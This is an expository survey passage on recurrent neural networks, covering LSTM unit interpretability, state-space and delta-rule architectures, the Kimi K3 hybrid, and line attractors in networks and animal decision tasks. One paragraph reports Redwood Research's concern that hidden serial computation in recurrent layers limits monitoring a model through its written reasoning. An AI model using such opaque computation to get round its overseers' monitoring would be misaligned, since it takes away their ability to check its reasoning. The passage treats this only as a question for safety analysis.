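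This method finds correlations, which are easy to overrate when a few striking cells are picked out of hundreds. Karpathy's team did not change the cells to see the effect. They did compare the LSTM with a model that predicts from counts of the last 20 characters, to test whether the network as a whole used long-range information. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks and closing brackets. For the closing braces that end a block of code, its advantage was small when the opening brace was within 20 characters, increased until the distance reached about 60, and then slowly shrank. Some part of the state must therefore carry information about open braces, but the comparison does not show that the labelled cells carry it.

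The same experiments bear on the dispute about starting small. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of a model that sees one previous character, then those of models that see two, three and four. This agrees with Rohde and Plaut's argument that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first, even without staged training.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) also changed a unit's value in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

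Radford and his co-authors then trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the network's final cell state. One unit contributed far more than the others. On a standard set of IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, while all 4,096 units gave 92.88%. The team concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But other units could also have held weaker copies of the same information, since adding such copies to the probe would not raise its accuracy much.

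To test whether the unit affects the output, Radford and colleagues fixed it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The network wrote praise when the unit was at 1, such as a review that began "Best hammock ever!", and complaints when it was at −1. Some of the complaints included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones, an imbalance the researchers point out. The samples are evidence that the unit influences the output, but the researchers published only a handful of random ones and did not report a measured success rate.

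The label "sentiment" also has limits, since here it means something like the tone of an Amazon review. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold. The network was trained only on product reviews, so it probably missed things that matter to a restaurant's customers, such as hospitality.

Radford and his co-authors called it an open question why one unit carries so much information about a review's tone, and they offered two guesses. The first is that tone helps to predict a review's next words, so training favours representing it. The second is that gates multiply each cell separately, which may favour codes that give a feature its own cell. The second guess is plausible, since the network can then keep or clear the feature with a single forget gate.

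### Units for singular and plural

The most thorough of these studies is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). It examines an existing network with two hidden layers of 650 units each, which other researchers had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, without any specific training on grammar.

Lakretz and colleagues tested number agreement. After "the boy near the cars", the network should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the closer noun, "cars", is plural. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then removed each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero, and ran the tests again.

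Only two units, when removed, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50%) on the sentences with a distracting noun. The table shows accuracy before and after removal, where "little change" means a fall of under 10%.

| Test | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
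| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

Unit 776 thus matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. At a singular subject, the forget gate of unit 988 clears the cell and the input gate opens to write a new value. While the network reads "near the cars", the input gate is mostly closed and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value. The output gate releases the value when the network has to predict the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

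These gates need a signal that marks where the subject's clause ends. To find the source of that signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict how deeply each word is nested in its sentence's grammatical structure, using sentences in which depth did not simply increase with position. Unit 1150, one of the units the probe relied on most, stayed active from the main subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them, and then its activity dropped sharply. It had exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of the two number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their contents and block new ones.

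This is good evidence that the network uses grammatical structure. In every template of the agreement test, the subject was also the first noun, so the number units alone would fit a cruder rule such as "match the first noun". That rule does not explain why unit 1150 stays on past the verb of a relative clause. But unit 1150 cannot be essential on its own. Removing all the units that tracked depth damaged agreement across a distracting noun, while removing only unit 1150 did not have the consistent effect that removing 776 or 988 did. Other units presumably perform part of its function.

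The network also had a cruder memory for number. It did well on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" without either long-range number unit. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that encoded the number of the most recent noun, and removing them impaired performance on these easy sentences. A probe trained to read the subject's number from the rest of the network was accurate at first but became completely wrong around the second noun, because the same code now represented the number of "cars" instead of "boy". Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, so interference from the short-range units may have caused the mistakes.

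The main findings held in networks with other starting weights and settings. Lakretz and colleagues conjectured that the human brain has a similar division between short-range and long-range units. Their experiments give a precise hypothesis to test in the brain, but no evidence yet that it is true. The mechanism only holds a single fact until the network uses it, and involves no planning.

### Why most units have no label

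Lakretz and colleagues could explain the role of only a few of the 1,300 units. Most of the units that helped the probe read grammatical depth had no pattern that was easy to interpret. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warn that reading individual cells rarely leads to definite conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

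One reason is that a code can be distributed, as in the parity counter. The next layer takes weighted sums of many units, so it can read a fact spread over 50 units just as well as one that has its own unit. For example, *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) describes a network in which sentiment lies along a line of states that doesn't match any one unit.

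A network can also store the same fact in several units, so that removing one has little effect. The number units were easy to find partly because the artificial test sentences made the short-range copies useless. On the natural sentences, removing the singular unit made little difference, and the researchers would have overlooked it without the artificial ones. A unit without a label may therefore have an important role that nobody has devised the right test for.

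### A fixed-size state cannot copy everything

An LSTM has a fixed number of cells, which limits how much it can copy, however well its gates work. A state of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ histories. The network that Lakretz and colleagues studied has two lists of 650 numbers in each of its two layers, or 83,200 bits at 32 bits per number. A word drawn at random from its vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so even with a perfect code the network could not repeat more than about 5,300 random words without error. In practice it would fail far sooner. Real text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per word, but a fixed state can still store only a limited amount of it.

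The limit is on how much information the network holds, not how long it holds it. Brenner and Koppe gave networks a sequence of eight symbols, each drawn from four kinds, then 200 steps with no input, then a signal to repeat the sequence. Each sequence contains only 16 bits of information. A network that was linear apart from a single unit often recalled every sequence perfectly. Fully linear networks did better than chance, but noise easily disrupts such solutions.

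A network can have enough memory for a task and still not learn to use it. Karpathy's team noticed that if an LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it usually failed in nearly the same way when the name came up again a few words later, although remembering the name would have taken very little memory. Failures to reuse recent text accounted for about 6% of their best network's errors.

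A transformer avoids the limit because its store of results grows with the text. An attention layer can find the earlier "Mary" and copy what followed. But the layer has to compare each new token with all the previous ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. The store also takes up more memory as the text grows.

### Recurrence without a non-linear loop

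This cost gave researchers a reason to return to recurrence, but LSTMs had a practical problem of their own. Each step needs the previous hidden state, so a computer cannot work on all the steps of a training text at once, as it can with a transformer. State-space models remove the obstacle by taking the non-linear function out of the loop:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

Here A_t is a matrix, or table of numbers, that transforms the old state, and B_t is a matrix that transforms the input. Two steps in a row combine into one step of the same form, since multiplying by A₁ and then by A₂ is the same as multiplying once by A₂A₁. A computer can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 at the same time as steps 3 and 4, then combine the results, and get through 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. The model still uses non-linear functions, but applies them between layers.

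In S4, an influential model of this type from 2021, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba, from 2023, it depends on the current input, so it acts as a gate. But Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so it only scales each number in the state separately. A Mamba layer is a little like a set of LSTM cells whose gates respond to the current input but not to the previous hidden state.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that this change leaves S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, with much the same theoretical limits as transformers. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, none of these models can track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects when the text can be any length. A classical recurrent network can do so with one layer. They also proved that following a chess game is equally hard when the record gives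 only the squares each piece moves from and to.

Comparing scaling with swapping gives some intuition for the result. Multiplying a number by 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same answer in either order, but the order of swaps matters. If Alice and Bob trade coins and then Bob and Carl do, Alice's coin ends up with Carl. If Bob and Carl trade first, Alice's coin ends up with Bob. A layer that can only scale its old state has to rely on its inputs and on other layers to keep track of the order.

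Merrill and colleagues tested this on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. At each step, the model received one rearrangement and had to give the combined result so far. A single-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. They also did so on an easier task that, in theory, might not have required more layers, so part of the difficulty may lie in learning a solution and not only in representing one. S4 and Mamba did at least as well as the transformer, and often better, so their recurrence helped somewhat.

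*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, on rearrangements of five objects, transformers learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length, and Mamba did so to a lesser extent. This is a weakness because a recurrent update that worked properly would apply at every length.

Merrill and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the input choose the whole matrix instead of just its diagonal. One layer of this model solved the task, and the model could still be trained in parallel. But a full matrix for a state of 128 numbers has 16,384 entries, and the model has to produce a new matrix for every token.

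### Gated DeltaNet and its relatives

Later designs look for matrices that mix the numbers in the state but are cheap to compute. In DeltaNet, the state is itself a matrix M that works as a lookup table. Multiplying M by a list of numbers called a key, k, returns the value stored under that key. When a new value v arrives, the update is

M_t = M_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − M_(t-1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the new value and the value the memory currently returns for that key. Suppose the memory returns 5 and the new value is 8. With β at 1, the new value replaces the old one and the memory returns 8. With β at 0.5, it returns 6.5. A memory that added the new value to the old one would return 13.

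Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, a single number that fades the whole memory before each update. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate forget gate for each part of the key. It can therefore keep some features while discarding others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). If all these gates have the same value, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

The update also multiplies the old memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, which makes the update useful for tracking. If β is 2 and the key is (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two numbers exactly, so it can represent two people trading coins. If β is only 1, the same key replaces both numbers with their average, which destroys the record of who had which. For a state of one number, a β of 2 flips the sign, which is all the sign-flipping parity counter needs. It therefore matters a lot whether designers let β go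 up to 2.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, examined what such models still cannot do. Moving three objects round in a circle takes two swaps, each of them a reflection, and one update of this kind can perform only one. An earlier design, DeltaProduct, makes several updates per token, which takes more computation. Siems and colleagues found that KDA can perform the second reflection with almost no extra computation if its forget gates may be negative. They proved that one layer of the resulting model can track the same 60 rearrangements that Merrill and colleagues used. For Gated DeltaNet, they list four layers as sufficient and one as too few at fixed numerical precision.

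The extended model also generalised to longer sequences of rearrangements better than the other tested versions of KDA, and ran at 96–97% of KDA's speed. But in language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it did about as well as standard KDA. Either ordinary text seldom requires this sort of tracking, or the models have other ways to manage it. Average performance on text is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can track a changing state.

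These results concern what a layer can represent under exact or fixed-precision arithmetic. A swap or a rotation preserves the size of any error in the state, so small errors can build up over a long text. Siems and colleagues mention this as a known weakness of linear recurrent models. The 1994 trade-off applies here too, because a loop that neither shrinks nor enlarges its signal is easy to train but does not correct errors.

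The state can be small. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear network can track the arrangement of n objects with n − 1 numbers if every move is certain. Five objects therefore take four numbers. If the moves are uncertain, keeping a probability for every possible arrangement of five objects takes 120 numbers.

### Hybrid models in 2026

None of these designs removes the copying limit, because each still has a state of fixed size. Developers have therefore combined recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that such a hybrid beat full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, in comparisons designed to be fair. The comparison is close to a matched control, and it suggests that replacing much of the attention with recurrence does not have to reduce quality.

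Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is essentially a larger production version of that model, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and can take in a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the developers of SGLang, which is software for running such models. Kimi's own announcement ranked it below Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the best closed models of the time, but above the other models in its tests. Several other recent language models use KDA or Gated DeltaNet.

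On long texts, KDA layers use much less memory than standard attention. In each KDA layer, every head (one of several memories that work side by side) keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total, however long the text is, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A standard attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store more than that once the text passed 64 tokens. The model's 24 attention layers still keep results for every token, so it can look up and copy exact wording that its recurrent layers have lost.

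It is unclear from K3's high scores how much its recurrent layers contribute to its reasoning, because the model also writes a chain of thought and Moonshot changed other parts of the design at the same time. The recurrence does allow more hidden serial computation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that K3 has significantly more opaque serial depth per layer than standard transformers and finds this somewhat concerning for people who want to monitor a model by reading its text. The increase is small compared with what a non-linear loop would allow. Redwood puts every open model that reasons in text at 17,000 steps or fewer, whereas an LSTM that read a million tokens would have a hidden chain of at least a million steps.

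## Networks trained on a monkey's decision task: memory as a stable state

An LSTM cell holds a value as long as its forget gate stays close to 1. A network without gates can also hold a memory if its connections keep pulling its activity back to the same pattern. Neuroscientists use this idea to explain how a brain keeps something in mind, and have explored it by training recurrent networks on the same tasks as laboratory animals. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in such a network, so they may find a candidate mechanism that brain recordings alone would not reveal. But a network and an animal can solve the same task in different ways.

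### Hopfield's network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked how a physical system could recover a whole memory from part of it. His example was retrieving the full reference to a physics paper from one author's name and the year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentioned this kind of memory in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) when explaining Hopfield's share of the prize.

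The network has N units, each either on or off, and connections run between all of them. If on is 1 and off is −1, the weights that store a set of patterns are

T_ij = Σ p_i p_j

where T_ij is the weight between units i and j, p_i is the value of unit i in a pattern, and the sum runs over all the patterns. No unit connects to itself. Two units that agree in a pattern therefore get a more positive weight, and two that disagree get a more negative one. To recall a pattern, the units update one at a time in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and switches to 1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

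Hopfield proved that this process must come to rest by giving every state V of the network an energy, a term he borrowed from the physics of magnets:

E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j

The sum covers all pairs of different units. When a unit changes by ΔV_i, the energy changes by −ΔV_i times the unit's total input. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so each change lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop changing.

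Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight is 1 between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. If the network starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), unit 2 is wrong. It receives −1 from each of the other three units, for a total of −3, so it switches to −1. The totals for the other units are 1, 1 and −1, which match their current values, so they don't change. The energy falls from 0 to −6 and the network stops at the stored pattern.

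That pattern is a fixed point, because the update leaves it unchanged, and an attractor, because nearby states move towards it. Its mirror image, (−1, 1, −1, 1), is also an attractor, although nobody stored it. Starting from (1, 1, −1, −1), which differs from the stored pattern in two units, the network recovers the stored pattern if the second unit updates first and reaches the mirror image if the first unit does.

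Patterns interfere with each other because they share the same weights. Hopfield found that a network of N units could store about 0.15N random patterns before recall became badly unreliable. A network of 100 units recalled five patterns almost perfectly. When it stored fifteen, about half settled within five units of the correct pattern and the rest ended in quite different states. Adding more patterns made all of them irretrievable, unless the network had a way to forget old ones.

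The proof requires the weight from unit i to unit j to equal the weight from j to i, which training does not normally ensure. Hopfield also tried random unequal weights in networks of 30 units. These networks usually settled into one of a few stable states, though some cycled between states or wandered within a small region. Networks without an energy function can therefore also have attractors.

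A Hopfield network has two kinds of memory. Its weights hold every stored pattern, and its state holds the one it is currently recalling. But separate attractors are not much use for remembering an amount, such as how strongly the evidence so far favours one answer, because that requires a continuous range of stable states.

### Judging motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied a decision that needs such a memory. They showed two macaques a cloud of flickering dots for three-quarters of a second. The dots drifted mostly left or mostly right and were mostly red or mostly green. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. Because the display was noisy, a monkey could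 do better by adding up evidence over time than by relying on a single moment.

The team recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, an area of prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 recordings that mixed several neurons. A typical neuron responded to the coming choice, the cue, the motion and the colour at once, so its activity was hard to interpret alone. Mante and colleagues therefore treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space, as Jordan did with the units of a network. They used regression to find directions in this space that tracked the choice, motion, colour and context. Most of the neurons were recorded in separate sessions, so the point combines activity from many days and does not show the state of a brain at one moment.

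During a trial, the point moved gradually along the choice direction, as expected if the population was adding up evidence. Strong motion moved the point further along the motion direction when motion was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, even though the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. This was surprising because a common theory held that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The motion results agreed in both animals, but the colour results were clear in only one. In the other, they were partly consistent with early filtering.

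To find out how a circuit could receive both features and use only one, the team trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and had to output 1 or −1 at the end. The training used only the correct answers and no brain recordings. The network's activity still resembled the monkeys' in the main respects, including the strong response to irrelevant input, but the motion and colour signals faded before the end of the display in the monkeys and not in the network. Mante and colleagues suggested that the brain reduces its sensory input once it has reached a decision.

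### How to find the stable states

They analysed the network with a method that Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, had developed for networks whose workings nobody designed. It begins with the speed of the hidden state. If F(h) is the rate at which the state h changes when the input stays constant, then

q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²

is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state barely moves. The researcher runs the network on its task, saves some of the states it passes through, and uses them as starting points for a search. From each one, a computer adjusts the state, leaving the weights alone, until q is as small as possible. This also finds unstable fixed points, which simply running the network would usually miss because the state moves away from them.

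The next step is to approximate the network's behaviour near each of these points. For a small displacement δ from a fixed point h*,

dδ/dt ≈ J δ

where J is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on the rate of change of every other. The network as a whole is non-linear, but this approximation is linear, so it is possible to split a displacement into separate directions. In the simplest case, a displacement along one of them only grows or shrinks, as e^(λt), and the rate λ indicates what the network does with it.

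| Rate λ | A small displacement | What it means for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | Shrinks | The network forgets it |
| Close to zero | Stays about the same | The network stores it |
| Positive | Grows | The state leaves for somewhere else |

A rate just below zero therefore has the same effect as an LSTM's forget gate just below 1. Some directions come in pairs, and the state rotates in the plane each pair defines. Sussillo and Barak used such pairs to explain how a network produced waves of 51 different frequencies.

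Their clearest example is a network of 1,000 units that received brief pulses of 1 or −1 on three input lines and had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each line. The search found eight attractors, one for each possible combination of the three values. It also found saddle points between these memories, which attract the state from all directions but one. As Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle point until it crossed over to the next memory. The network developed this arrangement through training, whereas Hopfield built his patterns into the weights.

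A second network, of 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be of any size within a range. This requires storing two numbers, and the search found a two-dimensional sheet of almost fixed states. The state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a typical run took only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered for the task. When the researchers made small random changes to the weights, the drift got worse but the sheet remained.

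Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and did not know whether their method would work on harder ones. The linear approximation also holds only near the points where it is made. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead build small non-linear models around the fixed points of networks used in neuroscience.

### A line that adds up evidence

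In the network trained on the dots task, Mante and colleagues found many fixed points arranged approximately in a line along the choice direction. Displacements along the line persisted, while displacements in any other direction quickly died away. This is called a line attractor. Evidence for one answer moves the state one way along the line and evidence for the other moves it back, so the state's position is a running total of the evidence. Each end of the line has an ordinary attractor that corresponds to a final choice.

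There were two lines, one for each cue. The weights were the same in both cases, but the context signal moved the state to a different region, where the units sat on different parts of their S-shaped curves. A unit on a steep part passes on small changes in its input, while one on a flat part barely responds to them. A constant signal can therefore change how the network responds to its other inputs.

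A simplified example with two numbers shows how this selects the relevant feature. The first number is the position along the line, and the second is a displacement that fades. Whatever the cue, a pulse of motion adds (1, 1) to the state and a pulse of colour adds (1, −1). When the cue is for motion, the second number is added to the first as it fades, so the motion pulse ends at (2, 0) and the colour pulse at (0, 0). When the cue is for colour, the second number is subtracted instead, so the motion pulse ends at (0, 0) and the colour pulse at (2, 0). Both pulses at first move the state equally far towards the same choice, but the network then doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels that of the irrelevant one.

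Mante and colleagues describe this with a selection vector, s. A pulse i has a lasting effect on the total of

s · i

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. In the example, s is (1, 1) when the cue is for motion and (1, −1) when it is for colour. In the trained network, the selection vector was at right angles to the irrelevant input all along the line, and the linear approximation predicted the full network's response to short pulses well.

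The line depended on the training conditions. A network trained on strong, noise-free evidence learned a saddle point instead, and its state moved quickly to one of the two choices. It didn't need a running total, because the first moment of evidence was enough. It still selected the relevant feature in the same way.

Keeping a running total is a simple kind of thinking. The state combines many observations into one quantity and leaves out what is irrelevant, but the task doesn't require the network to consider possible actions and their results. The line also describes only part of what happens in the brain. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity in prefrontal cortex first accumulated along a straight line and then rotated.

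### The same line in networks that read reviews

Line attractors also appear in networks trained on tasks unrelated to the monkey's. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative and then searched for the networks' fixed points. These again formed an approximate line. Positive words moved the state one way along it and negative words the other way, and the classification depended on where the state ended up. The result held for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and on more than one set of reviews.

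This gives another way to see the single sentiment unit that Radford and his co-authors found in an LSTM. A cell with a forget gate near 1 is in effect a line of nearly stable states parallel to one unit's axis, though in general such a line can run at any angle.

A plain running total ignores word order. It would score "not good" by adding the effects of the two words, so a network that handles such phrases correctly must do more than add.

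### Several solutions to one task

Because the network resembled the monkeys, a changing selection vector became the leading explanation of how prefrontal cortex picks out the relevant feature. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this resemblance is much weaker evidence for the explanation than it seemed. Valerio Mante and David Sussillo, who worked on the original study, co-authored the 2024 paper.

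Their argument starts from the same product, s · i. To solve the task, a pulse must have a larger lasting effect when it is relevant than when it is not. If Δ stands for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for the average over them, then

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. The change in the input can itself be along the line or at right angles to it, which makes three mechanisms. Any network that accumulates evidence along parallel lines in the two contexts must use one of them or a mixture. The two-number example can be adapted to show all three for a pulse of motion:

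| Mechanism | Pulse when relevant | Pulse when irrelevant | Selection vector | Difference at once | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector changes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1), then (1, −1) when irrelevant | 0 | 2 |
| Input changes at right angles to the line | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) in both | 0 | 2 |
| Input changes along the line | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) in both | 2 | 2 |

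The last two columns show how much the state's position on the line differs between contexts. All three mechanisms end with the same difference, so a network's choices are not enough to identify which one it uses. In the brain, a change in the selection vector has to happen in the decision-making area itself, while a change in the input could come from the sensory areas that feed it.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights, and most relied mainly on changing the selection vector, as the 2013 network had. They then built networks by hand that used other mixtures. These all performed the task, and their average activity looked much like the monkeys'. The consistency of the trained networks therefore reflects a tendency of the training method and is not evidence that brains share it. The original analysis also used a form of linear approximation that could not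 have detected changes in the input in that type of network.

To see what animals do, the team trained rats on a sound version of the task. A rat heard 1.3 seconds of rapid clicks, each from the left or right and each high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials it had to judge which side had more clicks, and in others which pitch was more common. Because the clicks came at random but known times, the researchers could estimate how a single click affected the neurons' activity, which they did in seven rats.

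All the rats were good at the task, but how quickly the cue changed a click's effect on the choice direction varied. In some cases the difference appeared almost immediately, and in others it built up slowly. The speed for location did not predict the speed for pitch, even within the same rat.

This variation could have been noise in the measurements, so the team tested a prediction about behaviour. If the difference between relevant and irrelevant clicks builds up slowly, it has no time to develop for clicks just before the decision, and the rat should give both kinds almost equal weight. If the difference appears at once, the rat should distinguish late clicks just as well as early ones. The neural and behavioural measures agreed, with a correlation of −0.73 (negative because of how the two slopes are defined). Pagan and colleagues used the first half of each sound for the neural measure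 and the second half for the behavioural one, which makes a spurious match less likely. The result is good evidence that the differences between rats are real, and it supports the idea of a line attractor, which the prediction assumed. But it rests on only 14 data points, two for each rat.

The speed of the effect cannot distinguish the first two mechanisms in the table, because both start with no difference. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* takes it up as an open problem, using networks whose connections follow a few simple patterns. The monkey data have a similar limitation. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model directly to recordings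 from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Models whose recurrent dynamics changed with the context fitted as well as models whose inputs changed slightly instead.

### A small circuit inside the network

Langdon and Engel (2025) reached a more definite answer with a different method in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. They objected that directions such as the motion axis are derived from correlations, so a signal may be easy to find in the population's activity even though it has no effect on the choice. Similarly, a probe can detect information that the rest of a network never uses.

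They looked instead for a small circuit that could generate the activity. Their trained network had 50 units. The circuit they fitted to it had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. If x is the activity of the eight nodes, the activity of the full network is approximately

y = Q x

where Q is a matrix that spreads each node over many units. The method adjusts Q and the connections between the nodes until the circuit reproduces both the network's activity and its answers. The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity on data that they had not used for fitting.

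In this circuit, each sensory node excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. This is the old idea of filtering, but here the filtering happens inside the network that makes the decision. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, it would be a change in the input at right angles to the line, because the inhibition acts on sensory nodes that are separate from the choice nodes.

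Langdon and Engel then tested the small circuit by intervening on the full network. For any connection between two nodes of the circuit, Q specifies a matching pattern of changes to the full network's connections. When they made such changes, the network's choices changed as the circuit predicted. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, and it makes a convincing case that their network worked by inhibition. The 2013 network may have worked differently, because Langdon and Engel used separate excitatory and inhibitory units and a different function f, which may have led training to another solution.

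They also fitted the circuit to the monkey recordings and found a similar suppression of the irrelevant feature, although earlier analyses of the same data had found very little. They had no intervention to back up the fit to the monkey data. Pagan and colleagues, discussing other work on filtering, point out that a weak response to irrelevant information is also hard to interpret, because the effect of an input depends on its direction as well as its size. With a selection vector of (1, 1), a pulse of (3, −3) is three times as large as one of (1, 1) but has no lasting effect.

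The monkey recordings are therefore still compatible with more than one mechanism, and training more networks on the task is unlikely to settle which is correct. Pagan and colleagues think that recording many neurons at once, and using newer methods to estimate the dynamics from single trials, could let researchers measure the selection vector in each context. A more direct test would be to disturb the activity of an animal's neurons in a chosen direction and see whether the effect on its decision lasts, fades or reverses. In either experiment, researchers would need to report each animal's results separately, because an average over rats that use different mixtures of mechanisms might not describe any of them.

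## Tiny networks fitted to the choices of animals and people

The rats in Pagan and colleagues' study were all good at the same task but seemed to do it in different ways. A network trained only on correct answers cannot reflect these differences, because its training contains no information about any particular rat. Some researchers instead train recurrent networks to predict what one animal or person will choose next. If a monkey keeps choosing an option that no longer gives rewards, a good model of that monkey should predict the mistake.

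Training then minimises

error = −Σ log P(c_t)

where c_t is the choice the subject made on trial t and P(c_t) is the probability that the network gave it, based on the earlier trials. A choice that the network gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the error, and one that it gave 50% adds 0.69. It makes no difference to the error whether the choice was a good one.

### Six tasks and the standard models

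In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used this approach on six tasks in which the subject learns from rewards. In the simplest, reversal learning, a monkey chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. At some point the two probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and each state has its own chance of a reward. A third task also reverses which option usually leads to which state. The other three tasks were for people and had more options or more stages. The eight datasets came from monkeys, rats, mice and almost 3,900 people.

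Psychologists already have standard models for such tasks. Model-free reinforcement learning keeps a value Q for each option and updates it after a reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.3 and an option's value is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.65 and no reward lowers it to 0.35. A Bayesian model instead tracks the probability that the first option is currently better. If that probability is 50%, a reward from the first option raises it to 70%. Choosing the first option and getting no reward lowers it to 30%, as does a reward from the second option. Model-based reinforcement learning calculates an option's value from the states it is likely to lead to, which is a simple form of planning.

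Each of these models is a small recurrent system, since it carries one or more numbers from trial to trial and updates them by a fixed rule. Ji-An and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a GRU, usually of one to four units. The GRU receives the last choice, the resulting state and the reward, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. As the animal learns which option is better, the network represents this learning as a change in its hidden state, not its weights. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) applies networks to slower learning, in which mice pick up a new task and each trial changes how they decide.

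### How well the small networks predicted

A network of one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while a standard model has two to ten, so the network could fit past choices better just because it is more flexible. Ji-An and colleagues therefore divided each animal's trials into ten parts and tested every model on a part they had not used to train or select it.

In every animal dataset, networks predicted these held-out choices better than any of the more than 30 standard models. Two units were enough for the monkeys' reversal task and the rats' two-stage task, and four were enough for the mice whose task also reversed the links between options and states. Larger networks did no better. The small networks also predicted better than the ideal Bayesian models, which have the structure of the task built in, so the animals' choices were not optimal. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some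 of the improvements were modest.

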